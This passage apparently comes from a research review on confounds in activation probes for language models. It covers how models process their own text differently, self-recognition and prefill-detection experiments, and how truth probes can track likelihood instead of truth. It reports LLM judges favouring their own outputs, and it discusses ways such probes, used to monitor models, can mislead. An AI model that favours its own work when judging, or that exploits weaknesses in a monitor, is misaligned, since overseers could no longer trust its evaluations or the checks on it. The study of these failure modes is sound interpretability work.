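Activations reveal machine authorship better when the texts are more uniform. Chen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.84 on 64-token texts drawn from scientific abstracts, news, fiction and reviews. Ardoin and colleagues reached 0.99 on summaries half that length, but all their human texts came from one outlet and all their machine texts from one prompt. The methods also differ, so uniformity may not be the only reason for the gap. But many probing datasets are just as uniform, with all the human texts from one source and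 all the machine texts from one prompt.

### Telling one model's text from another's

Comparing models removes the contrast between human and machine prose, but models also differ from each other in style. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on features of the text, with no access to the activations of the models that wrote it. Given a reply by one of eight models from different families, a logistic regression identified the right model 81.4% of the time (chance is 12.5%). After the researchers removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, accuracy was still 67.0%. Classifiers also distinguished distilled students from their teachers, with accuracies of 75%, 78% and nearly 100% for three pairs (chance is 50%).

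A model's style is much less visible when the task restricts what the model can write. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on kinds of prompts it had not been trained on. It identified the author of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of rewritten texts and 39.4% of texts that combined given sources. A one-sentence news summary is similarly restricted, which makes it more likely that the near-perfect results on BBC summaries depended on features that machine summaries share.

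The activations of any model that processes these texts will reflect their style. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Cognitive Surgery* that a model's activations separate its own texts from others even when its answers about authorship are wrong. Activations that simply encode style could produce the same separation. To show that a model processes a text differently *because* it wrote it, an experiment has to give each model's texts both to that model and to another one.

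### Output entropy on own and other models' answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran such an experiment with five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. Each model answered 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, and then processed all five models' answers, each placed in the assistant's turn. For every model, the average entropy of its next-token predictions was lowest on its own answers.

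The result can't come from one model writing answers that are easy for all five models, because each set of answers produced the lowest entropy only in its own author. If authorship made no difference and the five models' results were independent, the chance of this outcome would be at most 1 in 3,125. Post-training could explain the result without the model having a concept of itself, by making its predictions narrowest on text in the style it has learned to produce.

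Output entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next, so it can rank texts differently from perplexity. Suppose that in one text the model always gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and one of them comes next. Its average entropy and surprisal are then both 0.69 nats, and the perplexity is 2. In another text, the model always gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, but one of the unlikely tokens comes next a fifth of the time. The average entropy is only 0.11 nats, but the average surprisal is 0.94 nats and the perplexity is 2.55. The second text would therefore seem more familiar than the first if judged by entropy, but less familiar if judged by perplexity.

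The experiment identifies a difference in output entropy that a probe could also use. A model computes its next-token prediction from its final activations, so those activations contain the information that determines output entropy. However, the experiment doesn't show that each model's own answers had the lowest perplexity.

The size of the entropy difference depends heavily on which texts are compared. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but those texts also differ in subject and format. When only the author differed and the questions and format were the same, models of about this size had 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower entropy on their own text. This difference also appeared when the researchers placed the answers in the user's turn or removed the chat format, though for Llama-3.1-70B it was largest in the assistant's turn.

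A model's advantage on its own text can shrink when the system prompt differs from the one used to write it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B answer under eight personas, including its default assistant character, and then process the answers under each persona. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. In a dataset of one model's honest and deceptive replies, the probing prompt could therefore match the writing prompt more closely for one class than for the other.

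### Model size and training

The entropy advantage grew with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters showed no advantage. Their entropy was as high on their own answers as on the other models' answers, or slightly higher. However, the comparison texts always came from the five large models. A small model's answers may differ from these in quality as well as authorship, which could hide an advantage or change its size.

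A small model's activations can still carry an authorship signal. Llama-3.2-1B showed nearly the same separation between its own summaries and the BBC's as the 8-billion-parameter models did. Finding no entropy difference in a small model therefore doesn't rule out the confound for a probe on its activations.

Training matters too. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had about the same entropy on the tuned version's answers as on other models' answers. But the base model hadn't written any of these answers, so we can't tell from this result how it would respond to its own text. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from every stage of post-training, allowed a better test because each checkpoint processed text it had written.

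| OLMo-3 checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without a chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference from other models' text | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than other models' text | Higher entropy |
| After direct preference optimisation | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower entropy, with a somewhat larger gap | Lower entropy, with a larger gap |

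Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey count both as off-policy methods, so the effect does not require training on text the model has just generated. They suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident there, which produces more low-surprisal tokens, which then make its predictions even more confident. They have not established this mechanism. All these models were well behind the most capable ones when the paper appeared, as Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge, so the results may not extend to current systems.

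### How activations represent surprise

To look for the source of the entropy difference, Asvin G. and Lindsey examined how Llama-3.1-70B represents the surprisal of each incoming token. They recorded layer-21 activations for many tokens, grouped the tokens into bins by surprisal, and averaged the activations in each bin. The averages formed a curve through activation space in order of surprisal. The same procedure produced similar curves for entropy and for moving averages of entropy over nearby tokens.

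They then compared the directions of these curves across models and texts. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the activations for a given value deviate from the average in the same direction, 0 means the directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. For web text, the directions were similar in the base and tuned models, with similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one of eight measures of entropy and surprisal. The similarities between the base model on web text and the tuned model on its own replies ranged from −0.06 to −0.38.

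That second comparison changes the model, the format and the author at once, so in a control the researchers kept the tuned model and the chat format and replaced only the model's replies with Qwen-2.5-3B's. The directions for the model's own replies and for Qwen's were still nearly at right angles. It is less clear how much of the curves' shape stays the same, because the reported figures differ. For the comparison between the base model and the tuned model's own replies, the main text reports similarities in shape of 0.2 to 0.5, while an appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight measures at layer 21.

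The control suggests that the tuned model represents surprise differently in its own replies, but the difference could also come from which words are surprising in each set of replies. A token with a surprisal of 3 nats may be an unusual choice of subject in Llama's own reply, and an ordinary word in Qwen's reply where Llama would have phrased the sentence differently. The two bins then contain different kinds of words, so averaging their activations could give different directions even if the model represents surprise in the same way. Asvin G. and Lindsey also took swapped-in replies only from Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model. A control with several authors and the same words in each bin would help separate these explanations.

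A direction that tracks surprisal in one kind of text may not track it in another. If a researcher measures such a direction on a model's own replies and removes it from the activations, the surprisal of text the model didn't write, such as human text, may still be readable from them.

### From surprise to output entropy

A further experiment tested whether a surprising token makes the model's next prediction less certain. The researchers took a fixed context in which the model's prediction had entropy $H$, appended one of 20 possible tokens from more to less probable, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. With $S$ for the surprisal of the appended token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

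$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The excess surprise, $S - H$, is how much more surprising the token was than the model's uncertainty implied. The slope $a$ was similar for the base model on web text and for the tuned model both on web text and at the start of a chat reply. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. If $H = 1$ nat, with illustrative values of $a = 0.2$ and $\beta = -0.3$, a token exactly as surprising as expected lowers the entropy to 0.7 nats, and one with a surprisal of 3 nats raises it to 1.1. With $\beta = 0$, the entropy would be 1.0 and 1.4 nats.

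The equation connects output entropy to likelihood. If the model samples from its unaltered distribution, the excess surprise of its own tokens averages zero. For foreign text, the average is the likelihood gap derived earlier, $H(p) - H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which is usually positive. Foreign text would then tend to keep output entropy higher, and likelihood would explain part of the entropy advantage. Low-temperature sampling has the opposite effect because it produces tokens with less surprise than expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy fell over the course of low-temperature text even in the base model, so a difference in temperature between two classes could also be mistaken for a difference in authorship.

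The intercept is harder to interpret because the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, while the web measurements came from partway through passages. That first token may determine much of what follows, which would lower the entropy regardless of how the model relates to its own text. The experiment also appended single tokens to a context and did not compare authors.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers moved the activations towards the average for a given level of surprisal while the model computed its prediction. Moving them towards high surprisal raised output entropy, and moving them towards low surprisal lowered it. Moving them along the directions that tracked entropy itself had almost no such effect. A shift along these directions across a range that corresponded to 0.93 nats changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The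 two tests used different layers and strengths, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, a quantity can be easy to read from activations even if changing it there has little effect on the model's output, so a probe's accuracy can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Surprise explains only part of how models respond to their own text. A follow-up paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), relates the entropy difference between personas to a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is under the persona that wrote it and under the default assistant. But a simple test of this kind failed when a distinctive persona was processing the text. The paper describes the mechanism as "only partly captured by any single linear quantity". If that is right, removing one direction from the activations, or matching two classes on one number such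 as perplexity, will probably leave enough information for a probe to tell the authors apart.

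## Is this the same as the model knowing it wrote the text?

A model can process its own text differently from other text without being able to identify it as its own. When asked, some post-trained models identify their own text better than chance and others don't. The results depend on what the alternatives are, how the question is worded and how the answers are scored. The answers also seem to depend on more than the probability the model assigns to the text.

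### Recognising and preferring one's own summaries

Much of this research grew out of using language models to judge other models' output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, investigated whether such judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-chat each summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. The researchers then showed a model two summaries of the same article, one its own, and asked which it had written or, in a separate prompt, which was better.

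GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy when the alternatives came from people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the other two models at all. When the prompt contained only one summary, GPT-4 was the only model that still separated the sources to any useful degree, even though it denied writing nearly all the summaries, including its own.

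Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's accuracy at recognising their own summaries to over 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes preference, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. Another explanation is that fine-tuning made the answers more consistent. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the two summaries swapped places. A model that mostly chooses by position scores close to 0.5 on both recognition and preference, so any training that weakens this habit could change both scores.

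Wataoka and colleagues proposed that a model could favour its own text without recognising it. They used 33,000 chatbot dialogues in which people had chosen the better of two replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. The researchers then compared pairs of replies with similar differences in perplexity. For four of the six judges whose perplexities were available, a reply with a given perplexity advantage won about as often whether the judge or another model had written it. A judge that favours predictable text would favour its own, because its own text is usually more predictable to it.

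This explanation covers only preference, since Wataoka and colleagues never asked the models who had written a reply. It also leaves out GPT-4, which had the strongest bias in their data and was best at recognizing its own text in the earlier experiment.

### Perplexity and authorship claims

If models also used perplexity to judge authorship, their answers should follow it. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with the four datasets described earlier. In one version of the task, the model saw a single text with the article and instructions behind it, and answered whether it had written the text. They compared the probability of "yes" for the model's own text and for the human text on the same article. The table compares these results with those the model would have achieved by always choosing the text with the lower perplexity.

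| Dataset | Choosing the lower perplexity | Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers | Base version's answers about its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 80% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSum | 54% | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly | 64% | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| SAD | 99% | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The tuned model did better than chance on every dataset except Dolly, where its result was not statistically significant. Relying on perplexity would have improved its results on three of the datasets but worsened them on XSum, so its answers don't look like a noisy reading of perplexity.

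The correlations support the same conclusion. In a version of the test that showed the model two texts side by side, Ackerman and Panickssery compared the ratio of the texts' perplexities with the ratio of the probabilities that the model gave to having written each. If the model tends to claim the more predictable text, the correlation should be negative. The strongest correlation they found was +0.16, for pairs that included the base model's text. For pairs that included human text, no correlation exceeded 0.06 in either direction. These figures use perplexity averaged over a whole text, so the model could still respond to the surprisal of a few telling words.

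Length mattered more. Llama's texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four datasets, and the model used this difference to tell them apart. After the researchers cut all texts to the same length, it could still distinguish its own text from human text and from its base version's text, but mostly not from other models' text. The tuned model may therefore be partly recognising the general style of a chat assistant.

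### A vector that controls the answer

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for the authorship judgement in the activations. They selected 290 pairs of texts, one written by the model and one by a human, for which Llama answered both authorship questions correctly. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for the model's texts, then removed the parts of this difference that only reflected a choice between answers such as "A" and "B" or words such as "I" and "someone".

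Adding the resulting vector to the middle layers, around layer 16 of 32, made the model claim it had written every text. Subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the activations, the share of texts the model claimed fell from about half to under 30%. They could also change the verdict by adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, and not to the token that produces the answer. This worked even when the model had to choose which of two texts it had written, where neither answer by itself means "I wrote it".

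These experiments show that the vector influences authorship claims, but not that it represents authorship itself. The texts furthest along the vector were cheerful and conversational, and those furthest in the opposite direction were unpleasant or technically complex. The vector may largely encode the tone of a chat assistant, which the tuned model has learned to associate with itself.

The base model's result matters more for probing. Its answers about its own text were at chance on all four datasets, yet its activations, averaged over layers and tokens, lay further along the vector for self-written text than for other text, as the tuned model's did. The base model's activations therefore contained information about authorship that its answers did not reflect. In the tuned model alone, a text's position along the vector also predicted the probability that the model would claim it, but the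 correlation was weak, at 0.11 for the model's own continuations in SAD.

### Ten models that mostly fail

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts asked for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged every text, first answering whether it was the author and then choosing the author from a list of all ten models.

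On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. A model that always answers "no" would score 90%, because nine texts in ten come from other models. In the second task, the models named the right author in 10 to 11% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40%. Telling them that one of the ten models had written the text didn't change the main results.

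Differences in test design explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies. Bai and colleagues left out human text, which models most easily distinguish from their own. They also showed one text at a time, which had also reduced recognition in the 2024 experiment.

Every model in the study had an F1 score below 0.30, but these scores alone can't distinguish a weak ability to recognise its own text from none. F1 combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. Suppose one text in ten is the model's own, and it answers "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others. It has some ability to recognise its own text, but its F1 score is only 0.28. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 69%, well below the 90% it would get by always answering "no".

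The second task has a similar limitation. GPT-4.1 always named itself, and any model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 10%, even if it assigns that answer a higher probability for some texts than for others. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this problem by comparing the probability of "yes" between two texts, which cancels a general tendency to claim or deny authorship.

Some of those tendencies have little to do with the text. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 settled on "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. *Know Thyself?* shows that these models' answers are a poor guide to who wrote a text. Bai and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results don't show what a probe could detect.

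### Which texts the assistant claims

A larger Llama model gives clearer answers than the 8-billion-parameter one, but it also identifies other text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged about 30 one-sentence news summaries from each of several sources. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries at temperatures up to 1, and a similar probability to having written its base model's summaries. A "yes" from this model therefore seems to show only that it could have written the text.

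The model assigned a probability near zero to having written human summaries or well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence. Its output entropy on memorised text is very low, so if it based these judgements on how confidently it could predict a text, the well-known texts would have received the highest probabilities.

The paper then varied the author in a more controlled way. The same Llama model wrote summaries under 22 personas, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and its default assistant character judged them. The average probability of claiming a summary ranged from 0.89 for the librarian's to 0.05 for the pirate's. The best predictor based on entropy was a difference:

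$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

Here $H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions while it processes persona $p$'s text as the assistant, and $H_p(\text{text}_p)$ is the same quantity when the model is prompted to be persona $p$. Subtracting the second term removes much of the entropy that arises because a text is hard for any reader to predict. Suppose the pirate's summary has an entropy of 1.2 nats under the assistant prompt and 0.7 under the pirate prompt, while a summary about an obscure topic has 1.2 under both. The difference is 0.5 nats for the pirate's summary and zero for the other, so the assistant should be more likely to claim the summary about the obscure topic as its own.

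Across the 22 personas, the gap correlated at −0.81 with the assistant's claims, accounting for about two-thirds of their variation. The distance between the persona's activations and the assistant's, measured in an early layer, correlated slightly more strongly, at −0.88. Because a pirate persona differs from the assistant in vocabulary, tone and predictability, the experiment can't show which of these the model uses.

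The predictor fails when a persona other than the assistant does the judging. It can be generalised by comparing the judging persona's entropy, instead of the assistant's, with that of the persona that wrote the text. This works for personas close to the assistant, such as the professor and the librarian, but not for distinctive ones, whose judgements aren't symmetrical. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

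For distinctive personas, a different comparison worked better:

$$\Delta H_A = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}) - H_e(\text{text})$$

This measures how much lower the entropy is for the judging persona $e$ than for the assistant on the same text, whoever wrote it. When the assistant is the judge, the two terms are identical, so the measure is always zero and predicts nothing. The paper therefore needs one rule for personas near the assistant and another for distant ones. Even when the choice of rule was fitted on the other personas, predictions for a held-out persona correlated at only 0.47 with its actual claims. All these results come from one model and one kind of text.

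### Detecting a prefilled answer

A model can also be asked whether someone else inserted the beginning of its current answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and prefilling the answer with "Haggis is", which the model had written in reply to a prompt about haggis. The prefill was off-policy because the model would probably have chosen another food. For five such prompts, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been prefilled.

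To find out what this verdict depends on, the researchers changed the model's stored record of the question. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. After the model had processed the haggis answer, the researchers replaced the open question's keys and values with those of the question about haggis. The answer now fitted the question, and the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 in four of the five cases and to 0.16 in the fifth.

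The reverse replacement made the model report a prefill where there was none. The model answered the open question freely, and the researchers then substituted the record of a question about a different topic. This produced a false report for all eight topics they tried, though the best moment for the replacement varied.

The verdict appears to come from comparing the answer with the topic the question suggests. Replacing the record just before the verdict is enough to change the verdict, so the model makes this comparison late.

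Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether the comparison uses the directions that track entropy and surprisal. At each layer, they computed the difference $\Delta$ that the replacement made to what the later tokens drew from the question. They split it into two parts:

$$\Delta = P\Delta + (I - P)\Delta$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of $\Delta$ that lies in the subspace spanned by all the entropy and surprisal curves, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Adding $P\Delta$ alone left the verdict unchanged, while adding $(I-P)\Delta$ alone had the full effect of the replacement. The information that changed the verdict therefore lay outside the entropy and surprisal subspace. The activations for the answer itself were unchanged throughout, including any record of how surprising its opening had been, but they were not enough to preserve the "prefilled" verdict.

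Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this could reconcile the earlier findings. A model's preference for its own text may depend on something close to perplexity, while its reports about authorship use a separate mechanism. But they tested only one model, on eight pairs of prompts with an obvious topic mismatch, and did not measure preferences.

A steering experiment in the persona paper complicates this account. When early-layer activations were moved along the main direction for entropy, towards low entropy, the model claimed to have written news summaries with a probability of 0.99, whether the summaries were its own or human-written. Towards high entropy, the probability was about 0.05 for both. So an entropy direction can influence authorship reports, at least when the text is a quoted summary rather than the model's current answer.

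The details cast doubt on whether the model uses this direction to tell its own text from other text. At full strength, the intervention brought claims of authorship for both kinds of summary to the same level. It also worked when the researchers changed activations only at the tokens before the summary. When they changed activations only at the summary's tokens, the model's claims to its own text fell whichever way they moved the activations. The direction may instead affect how willing the model is to claim any text.

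### Style and preference in prefilled answers

Experiments with newer models separate two clues a prefill can contain, unfamiliar wording and an uncharacteristic opinion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* uses 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as tea or coffee. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all seven rephrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They inserted text arguing for either the model's usual choice or the other option. This text was the start of a visible chain of reasoning, the first words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply.

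The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects the prefill if it answers "not me" when asked whether all its previous text was its own. It resists if its final choice differs from the one the prefill argues for. Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the prefills that opposed its preference, depending on the type of insertion, and never flagged an untouched answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on prefilled and untouched answers, was therefore 55 to 68%. False positives were rare in the other models too, with the highest rate at 7.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none of the prefills.

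The researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its argument, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of opinion. The table gives odds ratios from a logistic regression, where a ratio of 1 means no effect and 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%.

| Model | Detection: another model's wording | Detection: opposing preference | Resistance: another model's wording | Resistance: opposing preference |
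|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 (not significant) | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 (not significant) | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

Detection depended much more on wording than on opinion in the Claude models, while resistance depended mainly on opinion in every model. A model that abandons a prefilled position may therefore be returning to its usual choice without having identified the text as foreign. Because the experiments measured only behaviour, we can't tell from the regression whether the Claude models respond to style itself or to the lower probability they probably assign to unfamiliar wording.

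Detection also depends on the question and the format. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning that opposed its preference rose from 72% to 96%. However, in 97% of the cases where it flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that marked the text as thinking. Opus rarely produces such a tag for casual questions, so this is better evidence that it detects unusual formatting than that it recognizes its own writing.

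On longer transcripts, Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own programming sessions from other models' but close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were also more likely to claim a session as their own if the programming task had succeeded.

### What a probe can detect when the model can't

A probe may detect that a model wrote a text even when the model fails to recognise it. To answer correctly, the model has to connect the information in its activations with a question about itself, and overcome any tendency to claim or deny authorship. A probe learns from labelled examples how activations relate to authorship. The base version of Llama 3 8B was at chance at recognising its own text, even though its activations differed by author. Asking a model whether it recognises the texts in a probing dataset is therefore not a useful check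 for the authorship confound.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the early layers responded more strongly to text the model had written, even when the text appeared alone with no question or prompt. A truth probe trained on bare statements could therefore pick up the same difference.

Equal perplexity doesn't remove the signal either. On XSum, where perplexity hardly separates Llama's summaries from human ones, the model's answers separated them better than perplexity could. The activations that produced those answers must therefore contain information about the author that average perplexity misses. The near-perfect separation of BBC summaries described earlier suggests that a trained classifier can extract far more of this information than appears in the model's answers.

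Removing the authorship vector would probably not solve the problem. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed it from the tokens of the texts being judged, the model became less confident in the correct answer in only 53 to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if the removal had no effect. Most of the information the model used to recognise its own text evidently lay in other directions, where a probe could still find it.

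## How can likelihood pass for truth in a probe?

A truth probe can detect likelihood instead of truth even if every statement in its dataset has the same author. People mostly write what they take to be true, so a model trained on their text usually assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones. A probe can then separate the two by detecting how probable a statement is. The most informative tests use statements that are true but improbable, or false but probable. Some early truth probes failed these tests, though likelihood doesn't account for everything that truth probes detect.

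### Why true statements tend to be more probable

Suppose a model has read "The city of Paris is in" and gives "France" a probability of 0.9, with the other 0.1 divided equally among 100 countries. The true ending has a surprisal of 0.1 nats, and each false one has 6.9. A simple fact has one true version and many false ones, which split the remaining probability. Researchers who choose the false version at random widen the gap further, because a random wrong country is usually less plausible than the model's most likely wrong answer.

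A false statement can be more probable than a true one. A model may assign low probability to an obscure fact because few texts mention it, and high probability to a popular misconception because many texts repeat it. Negation can also reverse the usual link between likelihood and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is still France, which makes the statement false.

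Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. They built the statements from fixed templates, with one dataset placing cities in countries and another translating Spanish words into English. For the false city statements, they sampled each country as often as it occurred in the true ones, so the country's name alone didn't indicate whether a statement was true. The correlation was still 0.85 for cities, and it was 0.95 for translations. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlations became −0.63 and −0.89.

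### Two directions that fit the same labels

Suppose the activation for a statement contains two features, one for truth and one for likelihood:

$$h = t\,\mathbf{u} + \ell\,\mathbf{v} + \text{noise}$$

Here $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, $\ell$ is the log-likelihood rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are directions in activation space. Apart from noise, a linear probe's score is $at + b\ell$, with weights $a$ and $b$ that depend on the training data. If $r$ is the correlation between truth and likelihood and the classes are balanced, true statements score higher than false ones by an average of $2(a + br)$. When $r$ is close to 1, the probe can fit the labels almost as well using likelihood as using truth, so training only weakly favors truth.

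A pure likelihood probe has $a = 0$. If $\ell$ is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the probe's AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this formula to Marks and Tegmark's correlations and adds a probe that weights truth and likelihood equally. Both columns of AUROCs are calculations that ignore noise, not measurements.

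| Dataset | Correlation of truth and log-probability | AUROC of a pure likelihood probe | AUROC of a probe with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

On the affirmative statements, these two probes are indistinguishable from a genuine truth probe. On the negated ones, the pure likelihood probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round, which shows that it isn't tracking truth. The mixed probe is harder to diagnose because its AUROC of 0.63 on negated translations suggests that the model hardly represents their truth, although in this example the activations encode it perfectly.

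### How predicting text can create a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that only learns to predict text would represent truth, using a transformer small enough to analyse mathematically. Each training example has the form $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects such as "the capital of France" and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes such as "Paris". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and both are random otherwise.

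A model that notices a wrong $y$ should expect $y'$ to be random too. If there are very many possible attributes, noticing this lowers the average surprisal of $y'$ by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 nats when half the examples are true and 0.06 when 99% are. Training to predict the next token therefore rewards the model for tracking truth, even though no example is labeled true or false.

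In the simplest version of the model, a single attention layer combines information about $x$ and $y$. Training gives its matrix $W$ roughly this effect:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)} \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

The vectors $e$ represent input tokens, and the vectors $u$ represent predictions. Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is correct, then $g(x) = y$ and $g^{-1}(y) = x$, so the terms cancel in pairs when the layer adds the two results. If $y$ is wrong, all four terms remain. If every coefficient is 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one.

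A normalisation step then rescales the whole activation vector to a fixed length. After a false pair, the leftover terms take up part of that length and weaken the prediction of $y'$, so the model is more confident after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the activations at $y$ are linearly separable by truth with normalisation but not without it. In a version with learned embeddings and 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500.

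This truth direction is also a likelihood direction. In the toy data, the correct attribute is the one that most often follows the subject, so a false attribute is always less likely. The circuit compares the model's prediction with the attribute in the text. The toy model explains how a representation of truth can arise from prediction, but it can't show that the representation tracks truth when the true attribute isn't the most likely one.

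The theory depends on false statements occurring together in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with annotated news articles, where two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. However, such labels record whether an event is presented as having happened, so the clustering may involve events reported as not having happened rather than false claims.

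Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts. When two false sentences preceded a factual statement, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower than after true sentences. Moving the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones raised that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may still compute its truth direction differently.

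### Non-factual text and negated statements

Marks and Tegmark wanted to check that their truth probes weren't just detecting probable text. They had LLaMA-13B write passages of up to 100 tokens without a prompt, and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The 10,000 texts in this dataset, called *likely*, include fragments of market reports and programming questions that break off in mid-sentence, so the final token rarely makes anything true or false. Apart from that token, the same model wrote both classes in the same way, so a probe can't separate them by authorship.

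Probes trained on *likely* and tested on true and false statements did well where truth and probability agreed, as in the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on some datasets where they disagreed. Probes trained to separate true from false number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. Number comparisons have little in common with translations, so these probes probably didn't rely on wording alone. But truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the translations, so this result doesn't rule out that the probes tracked likelihood.

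Probes trained on city statements together with their negations generalised better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone, mostly because they did better on negated translations. A likelihood cue that helps a probe classify "Paris is in France" misleads it on "Paris is not in France", so training on both makes the probe less likely to rely on that cue. In LLaMA-2-13B's early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for negated city statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association between words, and later layers a more abstract notion of truth.

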